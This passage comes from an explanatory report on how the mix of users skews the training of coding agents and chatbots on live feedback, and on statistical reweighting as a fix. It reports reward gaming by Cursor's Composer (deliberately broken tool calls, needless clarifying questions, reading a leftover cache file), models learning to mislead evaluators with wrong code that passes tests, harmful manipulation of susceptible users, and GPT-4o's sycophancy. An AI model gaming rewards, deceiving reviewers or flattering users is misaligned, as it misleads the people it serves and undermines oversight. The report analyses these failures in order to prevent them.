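Eshuijs and colleagues followed this up with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In each of three scenarios, they made half of the users susceptible and measured how much more harmfully the trained model treated those users than the rest. This gap shrank with model size in the therapy scenario (a rank correlation of −0.84) but grew with size in the other two, which involved risky decisions (0.81) and politics (0.72).

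In further tests, they traced the reversal to features of the scenarios, including the chatbot's role and how it could recognise a susceptible user. The therapy notes described the user's character outright, but in the other two scenarios the model had to infer it from how the user wrote, which larger models are presumably better at. A coding agent also has plenty of clues about its user, such as how precisely they phrase a request and whether they ask for tests. No one seems to have tested whether training on acceptances makes a coding agent do worse work for users who seem unlikely to check it.

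The follow-up used a different training method that compares several answers to the same user, so it can reinforce a harmful answer only if the model already produces it fairly often. Eshuijs and colleagues see this as a partial safeguard. Because they kept the split at half and half, their results don't show whether a 2% minority would still be enough under this method.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

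Training can also make reviewers worse at judging a model's work. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which compared people's judgments of a model's work before and after it was trained on human-like approval. In one task, the model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, it wrote Python programs, and evaluators had ten minutes and could run tests.

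| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers they approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward from judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more correct. Each story question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. Evaluators spent slightly longer checking programs after the models were trained, and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort.

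The programming result is more relevant to coding agents. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, some incorrect programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. The incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests even more. Developers who produce far more code than they can read rely on tests in much the same way.

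Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found serious problems with the story questions. During training, the program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model was never given the stories. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to give correct answers rather than ones that only sounded correct. Carroll also co-led the study on targeted manipulation.

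When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the harmful effect disappeared. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose when they kept the newer model and cut the stories again, so the choice of model also mattered. They re-ran only the version with general chatbot preferences and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues told them the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators often can't check everything.

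The flaws in the programming result are less serious. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions in that experiment were cut short, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not re-run it.

The original study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training with paid raters. It may be a better model of the airline case, where the customers who supply the reward cannot see whether the work is correct. It also provides little evidence about how novices and experts differ, because Wen and colleagues recruited experienced readers and programmers and did not compare evaluators of different ability.

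### Feedback in chat logs

Real users' reactions are messier than simulated ones. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of chatbot conversations. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs, and most wanted help with everyday tasks. LMSYS's users came to a website to compare chatbots.

In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were better written than average, but in LMSYS they were the worst written. Many of the LMSYS requests came from people who were trying to get a chatbot to do something harmful and praised it to encourage it. A company that trained on praise from both collections would therefore reward a model for breaking safety rules as well as for giving good help.

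Liu and colleagues then trained two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways. The simplest pushed the model towards answers that users had praised and away from those they had criticised. For the others, they had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to replace those that users had complained about, and trained on the replacements. They gave GPT-4o-mini the user's complaint in one version and only the original request in the other. The table gives the results for WildChat. MT-Bench consists of 80 short, hand-written questions, and WildBench consists of longer requests from real users.

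| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and criticism as rewards | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers, complaint not shown | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using praise and criticism as rewards helped Mistral and did almost nothing for Vicuna. Showing the complaint to the stronger model improved the results on short questions and made them worse on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because a complaint often reveals something the user left out of the request, so training on it teaches the model to guess at unspoken wishes. Guessing helps with a vague question but hurts when the user has already said exactly what they want. If so, feedback from people who write vague requests could make a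 model worse for people who write precise ones, the kind of conflict between groups that the theory describes. Liu and colleagues did not separate the users to test this, and they leave open whose preferences a model should follow.

Misread feedback probably explains some of the weak results. Liu and colleagues automatically labeled user messages as praise, criticism or neither, and only 55% of the labels were correct when checked against fully annotated conversations.

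### Novices and experts

None of these experiments compares an agent trained mainly on novices' feedback with one trained mainly on experts'. Kongsilp's lifelike user had a random personality, such as picky, polite or blunt, for each reaction, so no run had mostly polite users. Williams and colleagues varied the share of susceptible users, but those users differed from the others in how easily a chatbot could sway them rather than in what they knew.

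Two recent studies each come closer in one respect. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares feedback written in the style of ordinary users and of professional reviewers. Models trained on the user-style comments scored 32.8% on a set of mathematics tests, against 35.3% with reviewer-style comments and 27% before training. The gap is small, but the same language model wrote both kinds of comment in a single response, so the user-style comments may have been as well informed as the reviewer-style ones. *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) varies the mix of training data, from only experts at work to only experts' interactions with novices, but its model learns by copying actions rather than from approval.

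*REALM* (2026) trains models on labels from several simulated annotators of unequal reliability, but the labels are answers to fixed questions rather than reactions to an agent's work. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies an agent that learns from feedback after each task, but its main experiment assumes that the feedback is correct.

No published experiment appears to have trained a working agent on feedback from different proportions of novices and experts. A researcher could start with Kongsilp's public code, keep the number of lessons fixed, vary the share from users who miss faults, and plot the agent's final score. The weighted-average theory predicts little change until those users pass a tipping point. The first-night collapses suggest that the order of the lessons might matter as much as the proportions. If so, a few careless users in the first days could do more harm than many later.

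## What companies report from training on live users

Companies that train on live users have large numbers of real people with different habits and skills, which these experiments lacked. Three have published first-hand accounts: Cursor on its coding agent Composer, Meta on a social chatbot, and OpenAI on a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days. All three describe failures, and most of these are reward gaming (or reward hacking), in which a model raises its reward without doing what the company wanted. Gaming can look like the skew that comes from an uneven mix of users, but it has a different cause. It would continue even if every user were equally careful and sent the same number of signals, which would remove the skew.

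### Composer: a new version every five hours

Coding models mostly learn in simulated projects. Jackson and colleagues argue that a simulation can copy the computer fairly well but not the person using it, which is why Cursor also trains its Composer model on live users. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, and uses those rewards to adjust the model. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

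In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest. If the changes are relative and 20% of messages were dissatisfied before, as in the Qwen Team's conversations, 19.4% would be dissatisfied afterward. Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting levels, the number of users or the margins of error. Some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups may also be due to the faster responses.

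The averages could also hide a loss for some users. Suppose lenient reviewers account for 57% of the edits, as in the running example, and edits initially persist equally often in both groups. If persistence then rose by 6% among lenient reviewers and fell by 2.7% among careful ones, the average would still rise by about 2.3%.

Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two similar measures that Cursor uses to test changes to the software around the model. The first is the share of the agent's code that remains after fixed intervals. For the second, a language model reads the user's replies and judges whether the user was satisfied. Heule and Katz treat moving on to the next feature as strong evidence of success, and a pasted stack trace (the error listing a program prints when it crashes) as reliable evidence of failure. Crashes are hard to miss, so the stack-trace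 rule should work with almost any user. But a programmer who misses the leap-year fault also moves on to the next feature and leaves the faulty code in place, so both measures record a success.

Fast feedback adds to this problem. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a fault that surfaces at the month-end close comes too late to affect the reward.

### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

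Composer works by making tool calls, which are requests to read a file, run a command and so on. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail the task.

The simplified payoffs for Cursor Tab show why this works. A real attempt with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.15. A broken call is discarded, which has the same effect on the update as a reward of zero, so it does better than the real attempt. As training makes real attempts less likely, the alternatives, including broken calls, become more likely. Cursor solved this problem by counting broken calls as failures.

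In the other, subtler failure, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by not making any. Some clarifying questions are useful, but a quirk in the reward function kept favouring them however many Composer asked, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

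Both failures are examples of gaming. Cursor's scoring rules created the loopholes, which would have existed even if every user had been a careful expert. Gaming can also happen without users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes artificial training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that an agent had deleted from a working project. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out how the deleted function had been declared.

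Users differ in how often they want an agent to push back or ask for clarification, according to AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson. Training with a single reward for everyone produces one balance for all of them, as it does for how often Cursor Tab makes suggestions.

### Are real users less forgiving than a benchmark?

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any flaw in how Cursor collects data or computes the reward can become a loophole. But they argue that a model will find it harder to get away with cheating. In a simulation, cheating just produces a higher score, whereas people with work to finish will object, and their objections show Cursor what to fix. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward measures what users want, a model that raises it must be getting better.

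For this to work, users have to notice the fault, and their objections have to affect the reward or reach someone at Cursor. Users could easily see when Composer asked a question instead of editing a file, but the reward kept favouring the questions, and Cursor found out from its own monitoring.

Faults that users miss are a bigger problem. Suppose an update removes visible faults from 3 of every 100 edits but adds hidden faults to 10 others, and users complain about every fault they notice. If they notice a fifth of the hidden faults, complaints fall by one per 100 edits, even though seven more edits are faulty. If they notice half, complaints rise by two. Complaints fall whenever users notice fewer than 30% of the hidden faults, so whether live training encourages the update depends on the mix of users.

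As another safeguard, Cursor requires each version to pass a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. Epoch AI says the benchmark's tasks come from real Cursor sessions and are scored for correctness. The score doesn't depend on whether a user noticed a fault, so the benchmark could catch faults that live feedback misses. But according to AI Engineer, most of the tasks come from Cursor's own codebase, so they represent the work of a software company's engineers better than that of, say, a founder building a payment page.

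The tests also block only significant regressions. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release 67 versions in two weeks. If each scored a tenth of a point lower on the benchmark than the one before, the total loss would be almost seven points. Comparing each version only with its predecessor would show just a small drop each time, while comparing it with a fixed older version would reveal the total loss. Jackson and colleagues do not say which comparison Cursor makes.

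### Whose reactions reach Composer

Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* rules out training on the data of customers who have Privacy Mode on. If it is off, Cursor may use their prompts, code and editor actions. Cursor's *Privacy and data* adds that the mode is on by default for teams and that administrators can stop members from turning it off. The training signals therefore presumably come largely from people on individual plans. Like GitHub's exclusion of business customers, this probably leaves out many professionals whose colleagues review their code. The same Privacy Mode rule applies to the first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor, which Moon (2026) covers in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*.

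Cursor released the new Composer versions through Auto, a setting in which Cursor rather than the user chooses the model. Developers who always pick a specific model would have contributed little to this training, and they may have firmer views about quality.

Jackson and colleagues come closest to discussing the mix of users when they describe their plans. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and they say live training suits this because it learns from the interactions of a specific population. When Cursor trains on everyone whose data it can use, the model must also be learning from a specific population.

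### Why Meta did not train directly on thumbs-ups

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The chatbot is a social product rather than an agent that does work with tools, and Meta mainly wanted people to use it more. Its conversations seldom have a correct answer for a careless user to miss, so Meta's experience is more useful for understanding what a thumbs-up means than how reviewers overlook bugs.

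Meta trained models to predict several reactions, including whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. In a small study, these two predictions largely agreed with Meta's main reward model, which had learned from trained annotators' choices. But Nie and colleagues concluded that such predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning.

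One reason was that users tend to give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when flattery and pleasantries are common, so a chatbot trained on predicted thumbs-ups would learn to flatter. Users also tend to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer instead, so predicted thumbs-ups are higher for long answers than for questions.

Composer had the opposite problem for much the same reason. A question usually receives no feedback of its own, so training produces too many questions when acting without asking would probably be penalized, as with Composer's risky edits, and too few when it would probably earn a thumbs-up.

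The predictions also depended too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation and on the type of conversation. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation. A model could therefore predict a thumbs-up from the type of conversation alone, without using the reply. Suppose 90% of ratings are positive in role-play and 60% in image requests, with equal numbers of ratings in each. A model given only the conversation type would score a randomly chosen thumbs-up above a randomly chosen thumbs-down 70% of the time, counting ties as half.

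Meta instead uses predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversations as extra scores when it selects training examples. Its models write several replies to the same message, and Meta keeps the highest-scoring one if it clears a threshold. This probably limits the damage because the chosen reply is always one a model has already written, while reinforcement learning can keep changing the model towards whatever scores highest.

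A failure in November 2024 had made Meta more cautious. Its reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. In a week-long A/B test, about as many people used the chatbot, but they used it 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model, and now advise keeping the win rate on user conversations below 65%. Their own results only partly support that limit, because version 14 reached 68.1% and was one of the most successful versions. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and 11 for version 14.

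### How Meta balanced its data

Meta capped each character at 3% of the training conversations and sampled them so that language, region, purpose and conversation length matched either actual traffic or preset targets. However, Nie and colleagues mention no limit per user. Someone who talks to 20 characters could still supply many conversations, and matching actual traffic tends to preserve heavy users' existing share.

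Nie and colleagues do document one group of users whom the chatbot served badly. It often answered Hindi speakers in English, and the reward model favoured English replies to Hindi messages. Meta collected extra comparisons to correct this. Between versions 13 and 15, the share of replies in the right language rose from 45% to 87% for Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. Meta tracked each language separately, whereas an average over all languages could have hidden the problem. They do not say whether a shortage of ratings from Hindi speakers caused the bias.

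Meta's two measures of success also give heavy users different amounts of influence. "Breadth" is the share of periods in which a user was active, averaged over users, so no user can count for much more than another. "Depth" is total activity divided by the number of active users, so heavy users can dominate it. Suppose 10 of 100 active users send 200 messages a week each and the other 90 send 10 each. If a new version led the heavy users to send 30% more and everyone else to send 10% less, depth would rise by 18%, even though 90% of users were sending fewer messages.

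### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have combined to cause this, including new uses of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

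Adding a reward can change the outcome even if the old one is unchanged. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. The flattering answer wins once the thumbs reward makes up more than 37.5% of the total weight. This is the tipping-point formula for careful and lenient reviewers, with two rewards in place of the two groups. OpenAI did not give the actual weights.

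Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company released the new version because of the users' positive reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

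A few experts sensed a problem that a larger number of users did not report, but the experts' concern was vague and OpenAI published no comparison between groups of users. This is too little evidence to conclude that lenient reviewers outweighed careful ones. Weighting users differently might have helped if only some of them give flattery a thumbs-up, but it would not have helped if nearly everyone does. To find out, OpenAI would need to compare thumbs-up rates for frank and flattering answers within each type of user.

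User feedback also helped OpenAI discover the mistake. OpenAI monitored early use, including user reports, for two days after the release, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Perhaps flattery that pleases people once irritates them when repeated, which would fit OpenAI's explanation about short-term feedback.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, and to take hands-on testing more seriously. It also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help against flattery that users eventually tire of, though long-term satisfaction is hard to measure among people who leave. OpenAI also planned an early testing phase for volunteers, who are likely to be keener and more experienced than most of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week.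 They may therefore catch more problems but make the feedback less representative.

### What the companies do not disclose about their users

The three accounts lack most of the figures that would show how far the mix of users shaped each model.

| | Composer | CharacterFlywheel | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of signals from the heaviest users | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Event or user weighting in training | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
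| Limit on signals per user | Not stated | Not stated; 3% limit per character | Not stated |
| Balancing of training data | Not described | By language, region, purpose, length and other features | Not described |
| Results by users' experience or scrutiny | None | None | None |

Cursor, at least, could fill in part of this table from data it already has. Its public statistics group users into bands by token use. On one day in June 2026, for example, 81% of power users used subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of a task, compared with 15% of users in the middle band. Cursor could also report the change in how often edits persist for each band. Token use does not measure scrutiny, but if edits persisted more often among the heaviest users and less often among everyone else, that would be direct evidence that live training was serving one group at the expense of another.

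## Reweighting and stratifying by user type: the method and its limits

If Cursor compared its bands of users and found that live training favoured the heaviest users, it could give their signals less weight. Pollsters have used the same simple arithmetic for decades. But any such correction moves the agent towards a target population, meaning the users or the standard of judgment that the agent is meant to serve, and the company has to choose that target before it can calculate any weights.

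### Whose judgment should count

A company could weight all users equally, or give more weight to experts or to users with more at stake. These choices can produce different agents. In the running example, where one user in four is lenient, equal weighting favours behaviour A, the plain work that is more often correct. If the company instead weights users by the value of their work, and the average lenient user's work is worth more than three times the average careful user's, lenient users get over half the weight and training favours behaviour B, the polished but less reliable work.

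A founder building a payment page has a lot at stake, but he checks the page by seeing whether it loads. His stakes are a good reason to care whether the page is secure, but they don't make him a good judge of its security. So a company has to decide whose interests count separately from whose judgments count.

The case for favouring experts is about judgments, such as whether a date calculation is correct. A programmer who rejects one because it fails in leap years also protects the novice who would have accepted it, since the novice's program will break on 29 February too. In the running example, a modest extra weight for careful reviewers is enough to change the outcome. Lenient reviewers send four signals for every three from careful ones, so A wins once a careful signal has more than 4/3 the weight of a lenient one.

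Novices are users too, and not every rejection is about a defect. A novice may want the agent to explain each step and choose a simple method that she can maintain. An expert may reject such a response as slow and wordy. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) found similar differences between groups when 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 chatbots. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over, though neither group was necessarily mistaken.

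It seems reasonable to weight experts' feedback more heavily on whether work is correct, and to weight all users' feedback equally on how the agent should talk to them. This is hard to do because a user's decision to accept or reject work can reflect both correctness and preference. If a novice asks for a script to run once and an expert rejects it because it has no tests, it isn't obvious whether the expert found a defect or expressed a preference.

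### Changing the weights

Suppose the company settles on equal weight per user. One way to get there is post-stratification, which means computing the result for each group and then combining the groups in their target proportions. If $N_j$ is the size of group $j$ in the target population and $\hat{y}_j$ is the group's acceptance rate in the logs, the corrected rate is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat{y}_j}{\sum_j N_j}.$$

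The company can instead weight each signal by its group's target share divided by the group's share of the signals. Lenient reviewers are 25% of users and send 4/7 of the signals, so each of their signals gets a weight of $0.25/(4/7) = 0.4375$. Careful reviewers are 75% of users and send 3/7, so theirs get $0.75/(3/7) = 1.75$. With these weights the agent chooses A, as it did under user weighting. In training, the company would multiply each signal's term in the policy gradient by its weight.

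Inverse-propensity weighting gives each person a weight of one divided by the chance that their signals reach the data. In the earlier example of a short collection window, lenient users had a 40% chance of appearing and careful users a 10% chance, so out of 1,000 users, 100 lenient and 75 careful ones appear. Weights of 2.5 and 10 turn these back into the true numbers, 250 and 750. The estimated chance can depend on many things, such as the time of day and the user's subscription, so the company doesn't have to sort people into a few groups. But errors in the estimate matter most where the chance is small. If the company estimates the careful users' chance at 5% instead of 10%, it will give each of them a weight of 20, double the correct weight.

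Capping the number of signals per user is cruder but needs no information about user types. In the running example, a cap of two cuts lenient reviewers' share from 57% to 40%, which is enough for A to win, but it discards two of every seven signals. YouTube trains its recommender system on a fixed number of examples per user to stop a small group of very active viewers from dominating, according to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017). *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (Rendle, 2021) mentions giving heavy users lower weights as another way to do this.

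*A Simple yet Effective Negative Sampling Plugin for Constructing Positive Sample Pairs* (2026) uses a gentler version, which gives a user with $n$ interactions a weight of $1/\log(an+1)$, where the designer chooses the constant $a$. If this weight applies to every signal and $a$ is 1, lenient reviewers' share in the running example falls to 36%. The formula does less to limit extreme users. Someone who sends 1,000 signals would still have about 35 times the influence of someone who sends ten, compared with 100 times without the weight.

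The last method compares each acceptance with the user's own usual rate. With 1 for an acceptance, 0 for a rejection and $b_u$ for the share of suggestions that user $u$ normally accepts, the adjusted score is

$$\text{score} = y - b_u.$$

An acceptance from someone who accepts 95% of suggestions scores 0.05, while a rejection from the same person scores −0.95. This adjustment helps when different users see different work. Suppose two behaviours are equally good, and one group of users usually accepts 90% of suggestions while another usually accepts 50%. If the first group makes up 80% of the people who see one behaviour and 20% of those who see the other, the raw acceptance rates are 82% and 58%. After the adjustment, both behaviours average zero. Jiang and colleagues found that accepted suggestions also tended to come from projects with high past acceptance rates, so a company might want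 to adjust for each project's usual rate too.

The adjustment doesn't affect the choice between A and B when everyone sees both. It subtracts the same number from a lenient reviewer's score for each, so the 20-point preference for B remains. If the agent can choose to show nothing, which earns zero, it stops showing any suggestion less popular than the user's average, because the adjustment makes that suggestion's expected score negative. The user's average then rises, suggestions that used to be above it fall below, and the agent drops those too. To prevent this, the company could freeze each user's average, or use the adjusted scores only to choose between suggestions.

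### The cost in precision

Reweighting makes some signals count for more than others, so the result depends more heavily on fewer people. The statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much precision this costs. Suppose the signals are independent and equally variable, with variance $\sigma^2$, and signal $i$ has weight $w_i$. The variance of their weighted average is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}.$$

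An ordinary average of $m$ signals has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted signals that would be just as precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the running example, 1,000 signals include about 571 from lenient reviewers and 429 from careful ones. With weights of 0.4375 and 1.75, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,422, so the effective sample size is about 703. This 30% loss of precision is modest, and worth accepting to choose the right behaviour.

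Reweighting loses much more precision when the favoured group is rare. Suppose careful users send only 20 of 1,000 signals and the company wants to give them half the total weight. Each of their signals then gets a weight of 25, each of the other 980 gets about 0.51, and the effective sample size is about 78. For an acceptance rate near 75%, the margin of error grows from under 3 percentage points to almost 10. More signals from lenient users would barely help, because with only 20 careful signals the effective size can never exceed 80. Another 20 careful signals would almost double it. A weight of 25 also magnifies any mistake by a careful reviewer, and in Kongsilp's shopping experiments one to three mistaken lessons were enough to ruin an agent.

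A company can compromise by flattening the weights. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a method that raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, lenient reviewers in the running example keep 40% of the influence, A still wins, and the effective sample size is about 893. In the 2% case, the effective size rises from 78 to 640, but careful users' share of the influence falls from half to 12.5%.

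Kish's formula is an approximation. Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, notes that its usual justification holds only if people's chance of selection is unrelated to their answers. In the running example the two are related, because people who send more signals also judge differently. The error is small here. The exact figure would be 748 if all 1,000 signals concerned A, and 675 if they all concerned B. R Documentation's *Effective Sample Size and Weighting Efficiency* recommends proper standard errors over the formula for a similar reason.

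The assumption that signals are independent matters more. One person's signals tend to resemble each other, so the hundredth acceptance from a heavy user adds little information. In the extreme case where each user has one opinion and repeats it, the 1,000 signals contain the opinions of about 571 people, 143 of whom are counted four times. The effective sample size is then 368 with raw logs and 571 with equal weight per user, so reweighting improves precision. Real logs presumably fall between this case and full independence, so limiting heavy users probably reduces precision less than Kish's formula implies.

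### Correcting short A/B tests

Wang and colleagues, who showed that doubling the length of an A/B test only halves its heavy-user bias, also proposed a correction that doesn't require anyone to classify the users. It works by looking at how the result changes as the test gets longer. Let $h(k)$ be the measured effect after $k$ days and $a$ the true effect. If the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, then $h(k) \approx a + b/k$ for some constant $b$, and

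$$k\,h(k) - (k-1)\,h(k-1) \approx a.$$

They use the jackknife to estimate $h(k-1)$ without wasting data, leaving out each day in turn and averaging the results. In a simulated 14-day test with a true effect of 0.333, the correction changed the average error from 0.022 to −0.002. When the simulated feature also had a novelty effect that wore off with use, the error fell from 0.037 to 0.013. They report that the corrected short tests also came closer to the long-term results on several real datasets.

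The same formula works fairly well for the short collection windows described above. Of the users who have appeared, 35.0% are lenient after nine windows and 33.7% after ten. The formula gives $10 \times 33.7 - 9 \times 35.0 \approx 22\%$, which is closer to the true 25% than either percentage.

The method assumes that the new version does not change how often people use the product. This assumption is doubtful for a coding agent, because users who get worse work may leave. The method also corrects a measured average rather than individual signals, so a company could use it to decide whether to release a version but not to train one directly. It can't extrapolate to people who never appear in the data, such as Cursor's customers with Privacy Mode on.

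### The Xbox polls

*Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, by Wei Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015), describes what reweighting can do with a badly skewed sample. They ran a daily poll on Microsoft's Xbox for 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, and 345,858 people gave 750,148 interviews. Men were 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 were 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

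The researchers knew each person's sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Every combination of these makes 176,256 cells, or about two respondents per cell, so a separate average for each cell would have been useless. They used multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) instead:

1. They fitted a statistical model that predicted support for Barack Obama from all eight characteristics. Where a cell had few respondents, the model relied more on similar cells. An older woman in Ohio, for example, would get a prediction based partly on older women elsewhere and partly on other people in Ohio.
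2. They averaged the predictions over all the cells, weighting each by its share of voters in the 2008 exit polls.

On the day before the election, the corrected estimate was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. It was also accurate for groups that were scarce on Xbox. It put Obama's support among women aged 65 and over at 49.5%, against 48.5% in the exit poll.

A company could copy this method by training a reward model that takes the type of user as an input. The model would predict how each type would react to a piece of work, and the company would average the predictions, weighting each type by its target proportion. For types with little data, the model could use what it had learned from similar users. For example, it could predict how experienced programmers would react to payment code by combining what it had learned about each.

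Borrowing these methods from survey research has risks. *Multilevel Calibration Weighting for Survey Data* notes that plain post-stratification is feasible only with a few variables. Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) avoids this limit by using a model, but the model can extrapolate far from the data without anyone noticing. The pollsters could check their extrapolations against election results, whereas a company has no comparable check unless it arranges one.

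The choice of reweighting variables also matters. Rothschild and colleagues (2014) returned to the Xbox data and found that much of the apparent movement in the polls came from changes in whether Democrats or Republicans were answering, with little real change of opinion. Something similar could happen after a bad release. Suppose an agent is using behaviour B, and careful users are annoyed and halve their use of the agent. The acceptance rate in the raw logs rises from 77.1% to 81.8%, though no user has changed their opinion. Reweighting by subscription plan or country would not correct this if careful and lenient users were spread evenly across plans and countries.

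Pollsters also have the advantage that elections count opinions, so a correct estimate of what voters think is the right answer. No choice of variables can give a company this advantage, because a date calculation that fails in leap years is wrong even if most users think it works.

### Where the groups go wrong

A company needs only account numbers to weight users equally. To favour careful users, it has to know who they are, and usage logs don't record how carefully people check the agent's work. Years of experience and volume of use are poor stand-ins, as the usage data showed. Misclassifying users can do a lot of damage when they are heavy users. Suppose half of all users are lenient, they send four times as many signals as careful ones, and the company keeps only signals from users it labels careful. If its labels are right 80% of the time, it keeps 40 careful and 10 lenient users out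 of every 100, and the lenient users send half of the remaining signals. Keeping only one signal per user as well would cut their share to 20%, so the two methods are worth combining.

Even an accurate user-type label may apply to only some of a person's work. If an accountant accepts a script, that is good evidence that it follows the reconciliation rules but poor evidence that it stores passwords safely. The weight should therefore depend on both the user and the task, which divides the data into many more cells with fewer signals in each.

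Some cells will be empty, and no weight can supply the missing feedback. If only founders building shopping sites see a certain payment template, the data contains no feedback on it from careful reviewers. Company policy creates larger gaps. GitHub does not train on data from business customers. If those customers' programmers are the ones who would catch a fault, giving the remaining experts more weight helps only if they see the same work and judge it the same way. Training can also create gaps, because users can't react to a behaviour once the agent stops using it.

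Post-stratification gives the right answer if the signals from each group are like a random sample of that group, but people within a group can differ in how they judge the agent's work and how many signals they send. Suppose a group of ten experienced users includes nine careful ones and one who accepts whatever looks good and sends as many signals as the other nine combined. The lenient user then accounts for half of the group's average, and increasing the group's weight increases that user's influence too. The company could avoid this by weighting users equally within each group before combining the groups.

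The most basic limit of reweighting is that a weighted average always lies between the averages that go into it. Suppose B is correct 60% of the time, but its faults are so well hidden that even careful reviewers accept it 75% of the time, and lenient ones 90%. Every set of weights then gives a figure between 75% and 90%, above the true 60%, because reweighting changes how much each group's judgments count without making those judgments more accurate.

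### An agent that can tell users apart

So far the agent has had to treat everyone alike. An agent that can recognise its users can largely escape reweighting. Let $\pi(x \mid g)$ be the probability that the agent uses behaviour $x$ with a user from group $g$. Its expected acceptance rate is

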